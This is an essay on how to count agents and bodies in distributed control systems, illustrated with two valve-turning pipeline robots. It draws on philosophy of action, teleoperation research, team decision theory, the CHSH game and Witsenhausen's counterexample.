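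An agent controls a movement in this sense only if an aim explains the movement. If lightning strikes the control room and a stray signal from the computer turns a robot's wheel, the turn is more like an eye twitch than a wink. But the agent doesn't need to correct the movement as it happens. Kelley counts a frog's strike at a fly as an action, although the frog doesn't guide its tongue all the way. A turn commanded over a slow link could count as an action for the same reason, even if the computer can't adjust it until the next reading arrives.

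The theory is less helpful in deciding whose action the turn is. If the robots and the computer are parts of the same individual, a movement of the outlet robot's arm is a movement of that individual and can be its action. If they are not, the computer's action was sending the command. We therefore have to know where the individual ends before we can apply the theory. Kelley assumes that an individual consists only of a mind and a body, and expects virtual reality and brain–computer interfaces to undermine that assumption.

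### A body as the place where learned mappings meet

One way to find an agent's body without starting from its skin is to look at what it has learned to control. When an agent sends a command u to its muscles or motors, it senses some result y:

y = f(u)

To act on purpose, it needs to go the other way. It starts with the result y* that it wants to perceive and finds a command that will produce it:

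u = g(y*), where f(g(y*)) ≈ y*

The mapping g is an inverse of f. Usually more than one command is suitable, since a hand can reach a cup along many paths. The agent therefore also needs a way to choose between them, such as preferring the smoothest movement.

Agents seem to learn such mappings by acting. Held and Hein found that kittens had to move around on their own, rather than be carried, to learn to recognise the edge of a drop. Once a person has learned a mapping, they don't need to see the result each time. Someone wearing a blindfold can still raise an arm by aiming for where it should be.

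On this account, the body is where the mappings meet, roughly the thing whose states the agent both perceives and controls. Its boundary doesn't have to be the skin. For example, most people can't selectively tighten the large muscle of the inner thigh. A yoga teacher gets them to do it indirectly by telling them to press the back foot into the mat and try to drag it inwards. With enough practice, some may learn to tighten the muscle directly.

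The account also explains why a car can feel like an extension of its driver. An experienced driver, unlike a learner, can change speed without thinking about how hard to press the pedal. While driving, the driver perceives and controls the car's speed and direction, so the mappings meet in the car, and they meet in the driver's limbs again when the driver gets out. Something similar may happen in macaque brains, where a nerve cell that responds to objects near the arm may respond to objects near a tool while the animal is using it.

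The reinforcement-learning rule that an agent excludes anything it can't change at will would leave out both the car and the driver's foot. The idea of learned mappings is more useful here because it allows for imperfect control, as long as the agent can learn to compensate.

Suppose the inlet robot always stops 2 degrees short. After a few hundred turns, the computer learns to order 92 degrees to get 90. It senses the wheel's angle through the robot's reports and can set it through its commands, so the robot's arm is part of its body in this sense. Distance makes no difference as long as the reports keep coming. If the computer applied a fixed formula that included the extra 2 degrees, it would have the mapping from commands to angles without having learned it, and an engineer would have to correct the formula every time the robot was replaced.

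Whether we call the robot a body part or a tool then depends mostly on how the computer uses it. We usually pick up a tool with a body we already have, and put it down again. If the computer commands the same two robots all year and has no other means of moving anything, they are more like hands, whereas robots it borrows for an hour each from whichever are free in a shared depot are more like tools. There is no sharp line between these cases, and where we draw one hardly matters for predicting the pressure.

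If we use this account to find an agent's parts, the oil seems to be part of the computer's body, because the computer also perceives and controls its pressure. A defender could reply that a body is what many mappings share. The computer might use the wheel angles to hold 50 bar, drain the line or check for a sticking valve, whereas the pressure matters in only some of these tasks. This reply excludes the oil, but it makes the body's boundary depend on how many tasks the computer has learned.

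The more serious difficulty is that other people fit the account too. Suppose a technician always stops 2 degrees short, and the supervisor learns to ask for 92 degrees when 90 are needed. The supervisor has the same mapping as the computer and can see the result on a gauge, but the technician is not part of the supervisor's body. Learned control can help us distinguish a body part from equipment that is merely near the agent, but it can't rule out that the device is another agent.

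### Whether everything necessary is a part

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, defends a much more inclusive view, called extended agency. If an action needs several people and things, the agent that performs it consists of all of them. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the agent is the student together with the database, the software and the hardware. A person with a gun is a different agent from the same person without one, because the gun makes different actions possible. A combined agent may last only for one activity, after which its members join other combinations.

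Hanson uses this view to argue that moral responsibility belongs to the whole combination. When a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, or a parent takes away a toy that a child is misusing, Hanson thinks the sanction is best understood as breaking up the combination of driver and car, or child and toy, that made the offence possible. We would normally say that the driver or the child is being punished.

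Being necessary for an action is not enough to make something part of the agent that performs it. A theft requires something to steal, but nobody counts a stolen bicycle as part of the thief. The pipeline computer couldn't hold the pressure without handwheels, electricity and oil. If all of these were parts of the agent, there would be nothing left for it to act on, and the power company would be part of any agent who switches on a light. Kelley also denies that one person's action can extend into the movements of others, but for a different reason, which is that a person's action has to be an event with that person as its subject.

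Defenders of extended agency could accept these consequences. Hanson holds that what counts as an acting subject is a social construct that has varied between cultures and periods, so there may be no fact beyond convention that would make the conclusion of the bicycle example wrong. People have long treated clans and companies as subjects that can do wrong. But even if the choice is partly social, an engineer deciding where to intervene still has to separate the part of the combination that selects the actions from the parts that only make them possible.

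The view is more plausible as a claim about capability. Neither the computer nor a robot can hold 50 bar alone, so it makes sense to credit that ability to the combination. But it doesn't follow that each of them is part of the agent that decides to hold that pressure.

### When a component is an agent in its own right

If causal contribution is too weak a test, an alternative is to ask what a component would need to be an agent itself. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a software architecture for robots, counts a component as an agent if and only if it has its own lasting identity, its own goal and its own authority to make decisions. The paper summarises the distinction as "agents negotiate, tools are called". For example, a vision program that keeps no record between uses and runs only when the main program needs it is a tool.

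One of their own examples is a watchdog, a small program that restarts the robot's main software if it stops responding. Qin and colleagues don't count it as an agent, because it has no goals or decision authority. The same reasoning suggests the following results for some other components:

| Component | Its own persistent identity | Its own goal state | Its own decision authority | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
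| A thermostat | The device lasts, but keeps no record of itself | Somebody else sets the temperature | It follows one fixed rule | No |
| A robot's balance loop | Only as part of the robot | The designer chose "upright" | Only over the leg joints | No |
| A robot that turns its wheel on command | It may keep a log | The computer supplies each target | Only over how to carry out the turn | Probably not |
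| A robot with its own pressure program | It keeps its records from day to day | It stores 50 bar and pursues it without the computer | It chooses how far to turn | Probably |
| A human assistant at the valve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on what it means for a goal to be its own. If storing a target temperature and acting on it is enough, the thermostat meets that condition. It arguably meets the other two as well, since it remains the same device for years and turns on the heater without anyone's approval. But if an agent has to originate its goals, the pipeline robots fail whatever software they run, because an engineer chose the 50 bar target. A reasonable middle reading is that a component has its own goal if it keeps pursuing that goal even when it receives a conflicting command from elsewhere.

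An engineer can test this reading. Suppose the pressure has dropped to 48 bar, and the computer orders the outlet robot to open its valve further, which will lower the pressure even more. A robot without its own pressure goal will open the valve as ordered, but one with such a goal might open it a little and then close it again, or ask the computer to confirm the order.

Refusing the order isn't enough by itself. In AEROS, a separate rule-based layer checks every action and blocks any that break its safety rules:

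Π(a) = a if the action is allowed; otherwise nothing happens

This layer can prevent a movement, but it never chooses a different one to reach a goal. A robot that won't turn a wheel hard enough to break it may have only a rule of this kind. To show that the robot has its own goal, we would need to see it choose different actions as the pressure changes.

The slogan about calling and negotiating doesn't fit the human assistant well. The control room calls the technician, who turns the valve without any discussion but is still an agent. "Decision authority" is also ambiguous here, because it could mean permission to choose or the ability to choose. A company may forbid technicians to depart from an order, but they can still refuse. Ability matters more than permission for predicting what will happen, while both matter for allocating blame.

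Another problem is that one component may store the goal while another makes the choices. The main program in AEROS can use a language model as its planner. If the planner forgets everything after each use, it isn't an agent by this criterion, even if it works out every action the robot takes. Qin and colleagues avoid some of this problem by making the planner a replaceable part of the one persistent agent. But an engineer who looks only for agents may still overlook the component that makes the choices. Requiring persistence also seems too strict for a program that runs for ten minutes, pursues one goal resourcefully and then shuts down for good.

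Qin and colleagues combine the criterion with a design rule that each robot should contain exactly one agent. Applying the rule directly to the pipeline would give two agents, one per robot. But if one computer holds the memory and the goal and makes the decisions for both robots, the criterion gives one agent. The criterion is the better guide here because the rule is advice for building robots, not a way to count agents in an existing system.

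Qin and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter either. In simulation, AEROS completed all 100 trials of each of three household tasks, while two other ways of running the robot averaged 92.7%. Its success rate fell by 8.3 percentage points when they removed recovery actions and by 5.7 when they removed replanning. The advantage seems to come from these mechanisms, which a robot with several agents could also use. The researchers say that a rigorous comparison of single-agent and multi-agent designs has yet to be done, and acknowledge that splitting a robot between agents can speed up reasoning and contain faults.

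### One person with several bodies

People who control remote robots provide a different kind of evidence because they can report how it feels. Psychologists distinguish the sense of ownership, the feeling that a body part belongs to one's own body, from the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels that the arm is their own but not that they caused the movement.

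*The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* (Cornelio, Haggard and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions for a sense of agency: a person has to intend an outcome, voluntarily command a movement of their body, and find that the outcome occurs. The paper calls this body agency when the outcome is the movement itself, and external agency when the outcome is outside the body, such as a light coming on. Driving produces both, since the driver feels in control of their hands on the wheel and of the car.

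Both feelings can extend to a remote robot. *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment*, a review of research on remotely operated machines, reports that people felt ownership and agency over life-size androids that moved in time with them. Experimenters have also made people feel ownership over robot arms that don't look human. Seeing the arm from the robot's viewpoint probably helps, because the arm then appears where an arm should be.

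Controlling several bodies is harder than controlling one. *'I am both here and there' Parallel Control of Multiple Robotic Avatars* (2023) is about disabled café workers who operated more than one robot at a time. It explains that control is much easier when all the bodies perform the same action. When they have to do different things, designers usually add help, such as automatic movement or a button that triggers a prepared sequence.

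One operator with two pipeline robots would need this kind of help, because raising the pressure means opening the inlet and closing the outlet. How the help works affects how many agents there are. If a button starts a fixed quarter-turn at each end, the operator still makes the choices, and the robots are tools or extra limbs. If the operator only asks for another bar of pressure, and a program in each robot senses the pressure and works out the turn, the help may include other agents. The operator's experience could be much the same in both cases.

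*Knowing the intention behind limb movements of a partner increases embodiment* reports an experiment in which two people shared an avatar, a simulated body, and one arm moved entirely under the partner's control. Participants rated their sense of ownership of that arm and their sense of agency over it on a scale from −3 to +3. Across three conditions, median ownership ratings ranged from −2.25 to −1. When both partners had the same goal, the median agency rating was −0.75, still on the "no" side of the scale. Knowing what the partner was trying to do raised the ratings, but never to the level of an arm that participants controlled themselves.

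In *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues (2019) gave each of two users total, partial or no control over a single avatar. The users were good at estimating how much control they had, but when they could anticipate the avatar's movements, they reported a much stronger sense of agency than their control justified. They also moved their own bodies similarly whether or not they were in control, so an observer watching only the users would have learned little about who was moving the avatar.

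### What felt control can and cannot show

People can feel that they control something when they don't. *We Wait*, a study of immersive news, describes an experiment by Banakou and Slater in which participants' virtual bodies moved with them and then spontaneously spoke. The participants felt that they had spoken, though they had said nothing, and the experience affected how they really spoke afterwards. *Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking* later reported that a sense of agency over the speech did not necessarily change how people spoke afterwards. Other experimenters led people to believe that they were moving a virtual third hand with their thoughts. The hand moved correctly about 80% of the time regardless of their brain activity, but they still developed strong feelings of control over it.

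*Emergence of sense of body ownership but not agency* reports that people who trained with a virtual tool came to feel that it belonged to their body, but their sense of agency did not increase in the same way. Whether we counted the tool as part of the person would therefore depend on whether we used ownership or agency as the test.

People tend to feel responsible for an outcome when it closely follows their intention, and less so when the two don't match. In an experiment by González-Franco and colleagues, participants watched a virtual body make pre-recorded movements that were out of step with their own. Their average agency ratings were 1.2 or 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the order of the conditions.

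A long delay creates a similar mismatch between what operators do and what they see, even if the link carries every command accurately. This can weaken their sense of agency without moving control to another agent. The operators who put a peg in a hole on a satellite despite a 7-second delay clearly controlled the arm, regardless of how much control they felt.

Some researchers use a less direct measure than ratings. When people feel that they caused an effect, they tend to judge the interval between their action and the effect to be shorter than it was. Coyle and colleagues found that people shortened the interval more when they produced a tone by tapping their own arm than when they pressed a button. This measure avoids some problems with questionnaires, but it still concerns the person's experience, which can differ even when, as here, the person is the agent in both cases.

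This evidence is useful for designing a remote-control system. A surgeon or crane operator who feels no connection to the machine may use it badly, and Cornelio and colleagues argue that losing the sense of agency can make people give up on a system. We can also use it to estimate actual control to some extent, since Fribourg's participants estimated their share quite well. But we can't use it to determine how many agents there are. Suppose two people each have half the control of an avatar, and each feels responsible for 70% of what it does. Their feelings add up to 140%, and they don't show whether the pair act as one agent or two. The pipeline computer may also have no feelings to report.

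Suppose an operator has a lever for controlling the line, while each robot runs its own pressure program. When the pressure drops, the operator pushes the lever, and a minute later the pressure returns to 50 bar, as expected. After a month, the operator will probably feel in control. To check this, an engineer can disconnect the lever without telling anyone and open a drain in the line. If the pressure still recovers, the operator wasn't needed to maintain it.

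## Testing whether separate decision points act as one

If two pipeline robots each read their own gauge and work out their own turns, the system has two decision points. The robots might still have the same target, follow rules that one engineer wrote to work together, and exchange readings by radio. They could be one agent that acts in two places, or two agents that cooperate well.

### Teams

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory for groups in this position in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different variables and may have different information. The theory falls between the study of individual decisions and game theory, in which the players can want different things.

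A team's members all have the same payoff. On the pipeline, both robots would score points for keeping the pressure near 50 bar, and neither would get anything extra for its own valve. Each member follows a rule that gives an action for everything it might sense. What makes the theory useful for counting agents is that someone chooses all the rules together, before any member has sensed anything, so as to maximise

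E[ u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), δ₂(η₂(s))) ]

Here s is the state of the world, η₁(s) is the information that member 1 has in that state, δ₁ is member 1's rule, and u is the common payoff. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, suggest picturing a systems engineer who programs a set of computers linked by channels of limited capacity. The picture fits the pipeline well. It also shows that the theory leaves out incentives, since a computer runs whatever program it has and needs no reason to cooperate.

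Choosing rules together can give a better result than letting each member improve its own rule. Suppose each valve can be half open or fully open. The line earns 10 if both are fully open, 5 if both are half open, and nothing if they differ, because a safety switch stops the flow. If both valves are half open, neither robot can gain by changing alone, so two programs that adjust separately will stay there. An engineer who sets both rules at once will open both valves fully. In *Decentralized stochastic control*, Mahajan and Mannan (2013) call an arrangement that no member can improve alone "person-by-person optimal" and warn that it can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

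### What each decision point has to go on

The information structure of a team specifies what information each decision point has when it acts. In Mahajan and Mannan's definition, a decision point has at least its own past readings and actions, and at most everybody's:

own history ⊆ information at time t ⊆ everybody's history

The main cases between these limits look like this for the outlet robot:

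| Information structure | What the outlet robot can use | Example on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Both robots' readings up to now | A link with negligible delay |
| Delayed sharing | Its own readings up to now, and the inlet robot's up to k steps ago | A 2-second link with a reading every second, so k = 2 |
| Periodic sharing | Its own readings up to now, and the inlet robot's up to the last report | A report every hour |
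| No sharing | Its own readings only | No radio |

The amount of data that members exchange is a poor guide to how well they act together. Groves and Radner instead measure the value of communication, which is the team's expected payoff with a given kind of communication minus its expected payoff with none. In their simplest model, a manager divides a scarce resource among several factories, each with its own local conditions. The manager can either announce a single price and receive one demand figure from each factory, or receive everything the factories have observed. Both methods give the same expected payoff. Using prices and demands gives a lower payoff than a structure in which everyone has all the information, but the percentage loss shrinks towards zero as the number of factories grows.

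This result depends on the factories' output having a quadratic form and on local conditions being independent. But it shows that parts can exchange very little and still act almost as well as if they shared everything. In other problems, one missing bit causes a loss that planning cannot make up.

### Two valves and two signals

Suppose each valve has two settings, 0 and 1, and each robot receives an independent signal that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The valves' settings must match unless both signals are 1, in which case they must differ.

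| Inlet signal | Outlet signal | What the valves must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Match |
| 0 | 1 | Match |
| 1 | 0 | Match |
| 1 | 1 | Differ |

The robots can agree on any plan beforehand, but they can't communicate once the signals arrive. A plan then consists of four numbers. The inlet robot uses setting a₀ when its signal is 0 and a₁ when its signal is 1, and the outlet robot uses b₀ and b₁ in the same way. Two settings match when their sum is even and differ when it is odd, so a plan that always succeeds has to satisfy

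a₀ + b₀ = even

a₀ + b₁ = even

a₁ + b₀ = even

a₁ + b₁ = odd

The left sides of the four lines add up to an even total, because each of the four numbers appears exactly twice, but the right sides add up to an odd total, because three are even and one is odd. The four conditions therefore can't all be met, and every plan fails in at least one of the four cases. Always leaving both valves at 0 fails only when both signals are 1, so the best possible success rate is 3 in 4.

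Random choices don't help, even if both robots use the same list of coin tosses. A random plan is a mixture of fixed plans, so its success rate is an average of theirs, and none of them exceeds 3 in 4. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) makes this argument for all games of this type. Physicists call the robots' game the CHSH game, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Only robots that share a pair of entangled quantum particles could beat the limit without exchanging a message, succeeding about 85% of the time.

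With a radio link, the robots can succeed every time. The inlet robot sends its signal to the outlet robot and leaves its own valve at 0. The outlet robot moves its valve to 1 only if both signals are 1. This one-way, one-bit message raises the success rate from 3 in 4 to 4 in 4, so the value of communication is a quarter of the possible payoff.

An engineer can also use the 3-in-4 limit to detect a link that isn't on the wiring diagram. If the robots are cut off from each other and share no entangled particles, their chance of succeeding 40 times in a row is at most 0.75⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. After such a run, the engineer should look for a hidden connection, or for a common cause that makes the two signals less independent than they appeared.

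### When the message arrives too late

A working link is useful only if the message arrives before the robot has to act. Li, Kikura and colleagues (2026), in *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games*, write this condition in terms of two times. T_loc is the time from the arrival of a local signal to the deadline for acting on it, and T_comm is the shortest time in which a message can get from one place to the other. If

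T_loc < T_comm

each action can depend only on the local signal and on whatever the parts shared beforehand.

Say a message takes two seconds to get from one pipeline robot to the other, and each robot has to set its valve within one second of its signal. The radio may work perfectly, but the best success rate is back to 3 in 4. Sending both signals to the control room and letting the computer choose doesn't help if that route takes just as long. The inlet robot's previous signal may arrive in time for the next round, but it is no use either, because each new signal is independent of the last. (If the signals tended to stay the same for several rounds, old ones would be worth having.)

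Real systems have this problem too. Li and colleagues give the example of a firm that trades on two exchanges in New York. It has to make decisions within microseconds, but a message between the exchanges takes over 100 microseconds. *Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy* (2024) gives the general conditions: several parties observe and decide locally, the payoff depends on all their decisions, and there is too little time to exchange observations first. *Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems* (2026) describes the problem in computer networks, where waiting for fresh information can delay a decision unacceptably, while information collected earlier may be out of date.

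The same two-second link is more than good enough for holding the pressure, because even during a leak of 10 litres a second, a reading that is two seconds old is wrong by only 0.02 bar. The delay barely affects the robots in this task, but it loses them a quarter of their possible successes in the other. How closely two decision points work together therefore depends on the task and its deadline as well as the link.

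### Signalling through the plant

Parts with no message channel may still exchange information. For example, the inlet robot can change the pressure that the outlet robot's gauge measures. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem in which this kind of signalling makes a large difference.

In pipeline terms, the pressure starts at some random distance x₀ from its target. The distance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 bar. The inlet robot measures x₀ exactly, but it is expensive for it to do anything about it. It changes the distance to x₁. The outlet robot can make corrections for free, but its gauge has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 bar. It reads the gauge and makes a correction u₂, which should be as close to x₁ as possible. The two robots exchange no messages. The cost, in the form given by Lu and Li (2026), in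 *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, is

J = k² E[(x₁ − x₀)²] + E[(x₁ − u₂)²]

The first term is the penalty for the inlet robot's move, and the second is the error that remains at the end. In the standard benchmark k = 0.2, so k² is 0.04.

Linear rules, under which each robot acts in proportion to its reading, do badly in this problem, although they are the best possible for a single controller that has the same sort of costs and noise and remembers everything. If the inlet robot does nothing, the outlet robot's gauge error leaves a cost of 25/26, or about 0.962. If the inlet robot removes the whole distance by itself, the cost of its action is 0.04 × 25 = 1. The best linear rules have a cost of 0.960, barely lower than when the inlet robot does nothing.

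Now suppose the inlet robot moves the distance to exactly +5 if it starts above zero and to exactly −5 if it starts below. The outlet robot then only has to tell +5 from −5. With a gauge error of about 1 bar, it will confuse them less than once in a million times, so the second term almost disappears. The average size of x₀, ignoring its sign, is 3.99 bar, so the cost of the inlet robot's move is

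0.04 × (25 − 2 × 5 × 3.99 + 25) ≈ 0.404

Using more than two levels takes even less effort, because the inlet robot needs a smaller adjustment to reach the nearest one, and the levels are still far enough apart for the gauge to distinguish.

| What the inlet robot does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Removes the whole distance | 1.000 |
| Nothing | 0.962 |
| Follows the best linear rule | 0.960 |
| Moves to +5 or −5 | 0.404 |
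| Moves to one of seven levels | 0.171 |
| Follows the best rule known in 2012 | 0.167 |
| Sends x₀ to the outlet robot as a message | 0 |

The seven-level figure comes from *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020), which also describes an earlier finding that slightly sloping steps have a lower cost than flat ones. The value of 0.167 comes from *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012). With a real message channel, the inlet robot could leave the pressure alone and the outlet robot could correct it exactly, so the cost would be zero. Compared with the best linear rules, signalling through the oil therefore achieves about 83% of the cost reduction that a perfect message would.

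Signalling like this isn't always worthwhile. In a recent preprint, Lu and Li prove exactly when linear rules are best. If the standard deviation of the starting distance is no more than half that of the gauge error, linear rules are best however lightly the first controller's action is penalised. For a starting standard deviation of 5, their formula makes linear rules best only when k is at least about 1.98. This conflicts with the 2020 numerical paper, which treats a case with k = 1 and the same standard deviation as known to favour linear rules. The difference in performance there may be too small for a numerical search to find.

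Two parts can be linked through the plant as well as the wiring, so an engineer testing for a link needs to check both. The inlet robot may be signalling if it makes moves that look wasteful, such as pushing the pressure further from its target, and the pressures it leaves cluster around a few values. The engineer can then add random pressure changes larger than the gaps between those values. If the outlet robot's corrections get much worse, it was probably relying on those values. On a real pipeline, pressure changes travel too slowly for this channel to help the robots meet the one-second deadline in the two-valve problem.

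A link through the plant doesn't make two agents one, though, any more than adapting to each other does.

### The common-information coordinator

Planning for a team is hard because each member's best rule depends on the others' rules. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) simplify the problem by inventing a coordinator that receives only the information all the members share. The coordinator gives each member a "prescription", which is a rule the member uses to choose an action based on its private information.

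For example, suppose both pipeline robots are told whether the refinery's demand is normal or high, and each also has a private gauge that reads low or normal. Each robot has two possible moves. A complete rule gives a move for each of the four combinations of demand and gauge reading, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules per robot and 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of rules to compare.

The coordinator receives only the demand. When demand is high, it might send the outlet robot the prescription "close a little if your gauge is low, otherwise hold". Each robot has four possible prescriptions for a given level of demand, which makes 16 pairs. Because the coordinator can deal with normal and high demand separately, it compares 32 pairs, 16 for each level, instead of 256.

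The method also works over time. At each step, the members add some of their data to a shared memory, and the coordinator uses that memory to issue the next prescriptions. If Γ is the prescription for one member, y its current private reading, and m its private memory, then the member's action is

action = Γ(y, m)

The coordinator faces an ordinary problem with a single decision-maker who has incomplete information, and standard methods can solve it. Nayyar and colleagues prove that for every set of rules the members could follow, the coordinator has a way to issue prescriptions that gives the same expected cost, and that the reverse is also true.

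No one has to build the coordinator, because its calculations use only information that every member has, so each member can do them for itself. Mahajan and Mannan call it "fictitious" for this reason. On the pipeline, each robot could run its own copy of the coordinator's program. Both copies would receive the same demand figure and produce the same pair of prescriptions, and each robot would then apply the prescription meant for it.

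### Whether a team is one agent

Someone who thinks a team is one agent can point out that the conversion is exact. If the coordinator and the team have the same expected costs whatever rules they follow, it is hard to see what a single agent has that the team lacks. Being a single agent can't require every part to have all the information, because no physical agent meets that standard. The reflex that steadies a person's gaze, for example, works without most of the information the person has.

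The coordinator is fictitious, but that isn't a serious objection to counting the two robots as one agent either, because the calculations really happen, in both robots. Airliners and power stations often run the same program on several computers in case one fails, and we would normally call this one controller with backups. If the two robots compute the same joint plan from the same data and change it together when the data change, it seems arbitrary to require a separate central computer before counting them as one.

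The first objection is that the method applies too widely to tell us which teams are one agent. It finds a coordinator for every team that shares data in the required way, and Nayyar and colleagues include teams that share nothing. In that case the shared memory is always empty, so the coordinator never receives anything and can only give each member a complete set of instructions at the start. Even two valve controllers that leave the factory with matching instructions and never exchange another signal have a fictitious coordinator.

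The method also assumes a common payoff and a joint choice of rules, although these are much of what we want to find out. An engineer may have made the joint choice years ago. If someone later fitted a reversed inlet valve, a single agent that learned of the change could revise both rules to suit, but two robots with fixed instructions would carry on as before.

Both sides seem partly right. A system can be one agent without every decision point having all the information, but a team isn't one agent just because it can be modeled as one. It matters more whether something inside the boundary sets the rules for both places together and revises them within the time allowed for the task. If both robots run the coordinator's program and update their rules as a pair, we can reasonably count them as one agent that holds the pressure. If an engineer wrote the rules and left, the robots are two controllers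 following a joint plan.

This standard concerns only how a system selects and revises its actions. Some philosophers also require rational unity, meaning that an agent's beliefs and intentions fit together.

### A test for two decision points

To apply these ideas, an engineer needs to check the payoff, the choice of rules and the loss from unshared information.

The engineer can test for a common payoff by creating a conflict between one part's interest and the total. Suppose the inlet robot can make a turn that saves it 1 unit of battery but makes the outlet robot use 3 more. The inlet robot will refuse if it acts on the common payoff, because the total falls by 2, but will accept if it counts only its own battery. Parts that share a target in normal conditions may still fail this test. Passing it is not enough to show that there is one agent, just as terminal edges to a common goal were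 not enough.

Joint choice is easiest to detect when changing both rules is worthwhile but changing either one alone is not. In the example with half-open and fully open valves, the engineer could start the robots at half open and see whether both switch to fully open in the same round. If they do, something has probably chosen for both. The engineer can then look for it by interrupting the shared program, the link or the central computer and repeating the test. If the robots stay at half open, that is weaker evidence that they choose separately, because a single learning program can also get stuck on its second-best option.

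For the loss, the engineer compares three expected payoffs. V_full is the best that the team could achieve with full sharing, V_none is the best it could achieve with none, and V_actual is what it achieves with the links it has. The fraction of the value of communication that the team obtains is

r = (V_actual − V_none) / (V_full − V_none)

In the two-valve problem, V_full is 1 and V_none is 0.75. If messages arrive in time and the robots succeed every time, r is 1. If the messages arrive too late, r is 0. The engineer should calculate V_none with both messages and signals through the plant blocked, or the comparison will miss the link through the plant.

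If communication has no value for the task, V_full equals V_none and the fraction has no meaning. This would happen if each robot only had to keep its own tank full and no pipe connected the tanks. The robots would lose nothing by never communicating because they would have nothing to coordinate, so the lack of loss would not be evidence that they were one agent.

These are the results for some versions of the pipeline:

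| Arrangement | Common payoff? | Joint choice of rules? | Loss from unshared information | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program sets both rules, and messages arrive in time | Yes | Yes | None | One agent |
| One program sets both rules, but messages arrive after the deadline | Yes | Yes | Up to a quarter of successes in the two-valve problem | One agent whose parts act separately in each round |
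| An engineer wrote both rules and left | Yes | Only at the start | Depends on the links | Two controllers with a joint plan |
| Two firms each installed a program that aims for 50 bar | Perhaps | No | Often large | Two agents with the same goal |
| Each robot fills its own tank | It makes no difference | It makes no difference | None, because there is nothing to coordinate | Two separate tasks |

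In the second row, the description depends on what one wants to predict. To predict how the robots will respond next month to a new target, one should use a model with one agent, because the program will change both rules. Predicting a single round requires a model with two decision points, because neither robot's action can depend on the other's signal.

### Rivals who coordinate

Two rival companies could easily pass a careless version of the test, one that checks only whether the parts seem to be working toward the same result, whether they agreed on their rules, and whether they share their data. Suppose one company owns the inlet and the other the outlet, and both lose money whenever the pressure leaves 50 bar. Their engineers choose a pair of rules together and give each other access to all the gauges. In a year of ordinary operation, the robots do exactly what they would do if one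 company owned them both.

The careful version can also make two rivals look like one company if the engineer runs it while a contract is in force. Suppose the inlet's owner could make 100 by diverting some oil, which would cost the outlet's owner 300. A single company that owned both ends wouldn't divert it, because it would lose 200 overall. But if the rivals' contract requires full compensation for any damage, the inlet's owner would also lose 200, and so wouldn't divert it either.

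Managers who follow a team's rules don't necessarily share its payoff, because payments can also induce them to follow the rules. Groves and Radner mention in a footnote that suitable definitions of profit can give individual managers this incentive, and Groves studied the subject further in his 1973 paper *Incentives in Teams*.

The engineer has to find a case that the contract doesn't cover, or ask what each company would do if the contract ended. Without compensation, the inlet's owner would gain 100 by diverting the oil. The companies would also have a reason to mislead each other about their gauges, whereas a program that controls both valves has nothing to gain by sending itself false readings.

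Sometimes no such case is available. The contract might cover everything at all likely to happen, with penalties that neither company could afford. We could then reasonably treat the two companies as one agent when predicting the pressure, but not in a dispute over a burst pipe. The contract that makes them act together is an agreement between two parties, and either can break it.

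## Judging unity when minds and bodies do not match one to one

When two companies own one robot each, there are as many parties as robots. The numbers differ if one program commands both robots or if two programs share one robot. Philosophers have studied both mismatches in people, using the examples of groups that act together and patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected.

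### Why one body might make one agent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that a person's existence consists only of a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events. This view makes it hard to say why these events belong to one agent. In her 1989 reply, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard looks for the answer in what people have to do.

People have conflicting motives but only one body to act with. Suppose the two halves of your brain disagree, and each sends its own signals to your limbs. The halves of your body then try to do different things and neither half of the brain achieves its aim, so they have to settle on one course of action.

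Korsgaard adds that people who deliberate choose between their desires for reasons, rather than simply waiting to see which is strongest. In choosing for reasons, they treat some way of choosing as their own.

One body doesn't guarantee one agent over time, because a series of agents could occupy it in turn. Korsgaard replies, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She argues that most of what people care about, such as careers and friendships, takes years, and that the agent who occupies the body now can't pursue any of it without identifying with whoever occupies the body later.

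The argument doesn't depend on human bodies in particular, and Korsgaard says the body is the basic unit of action only given present technology. She considers Thomas Nagel's idea of people who are replaced by a replica every year from the age of 30. She counts such a series as one person because it could carry out long-term plans. But she doesn't count several simultaneous copies as one person, because they wouldn't necessarily lead a common life. By the same reasoning, installing identical programs in both pipeline robots would not make them one agent.

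### Two bodies and one pressure

Suppose one computer commands both robots, and one of its routines has a target of 55 bar, to speed up deliveries, while another has a target of 45 bar, to protect an old section of pipe. If the line had only one valve, the valve could be at only one angle, and the computer would have to settle the conflict. With two robots, it can carry out both orders. The inlet robot lets in an extra 10 litres a second, and the outlet robot lets out an extra 10. Both robots work correctly, but the pressure stays at 50 bar, so neither routine reaches its target.

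The conflict is now over the line's pressure instead of a limb. In the simple model, the line can't be at 45 and 55 bar at once, just as an arm can't be both raised and lowered. A shared task can therefore create the same need for agreement as a shared body.

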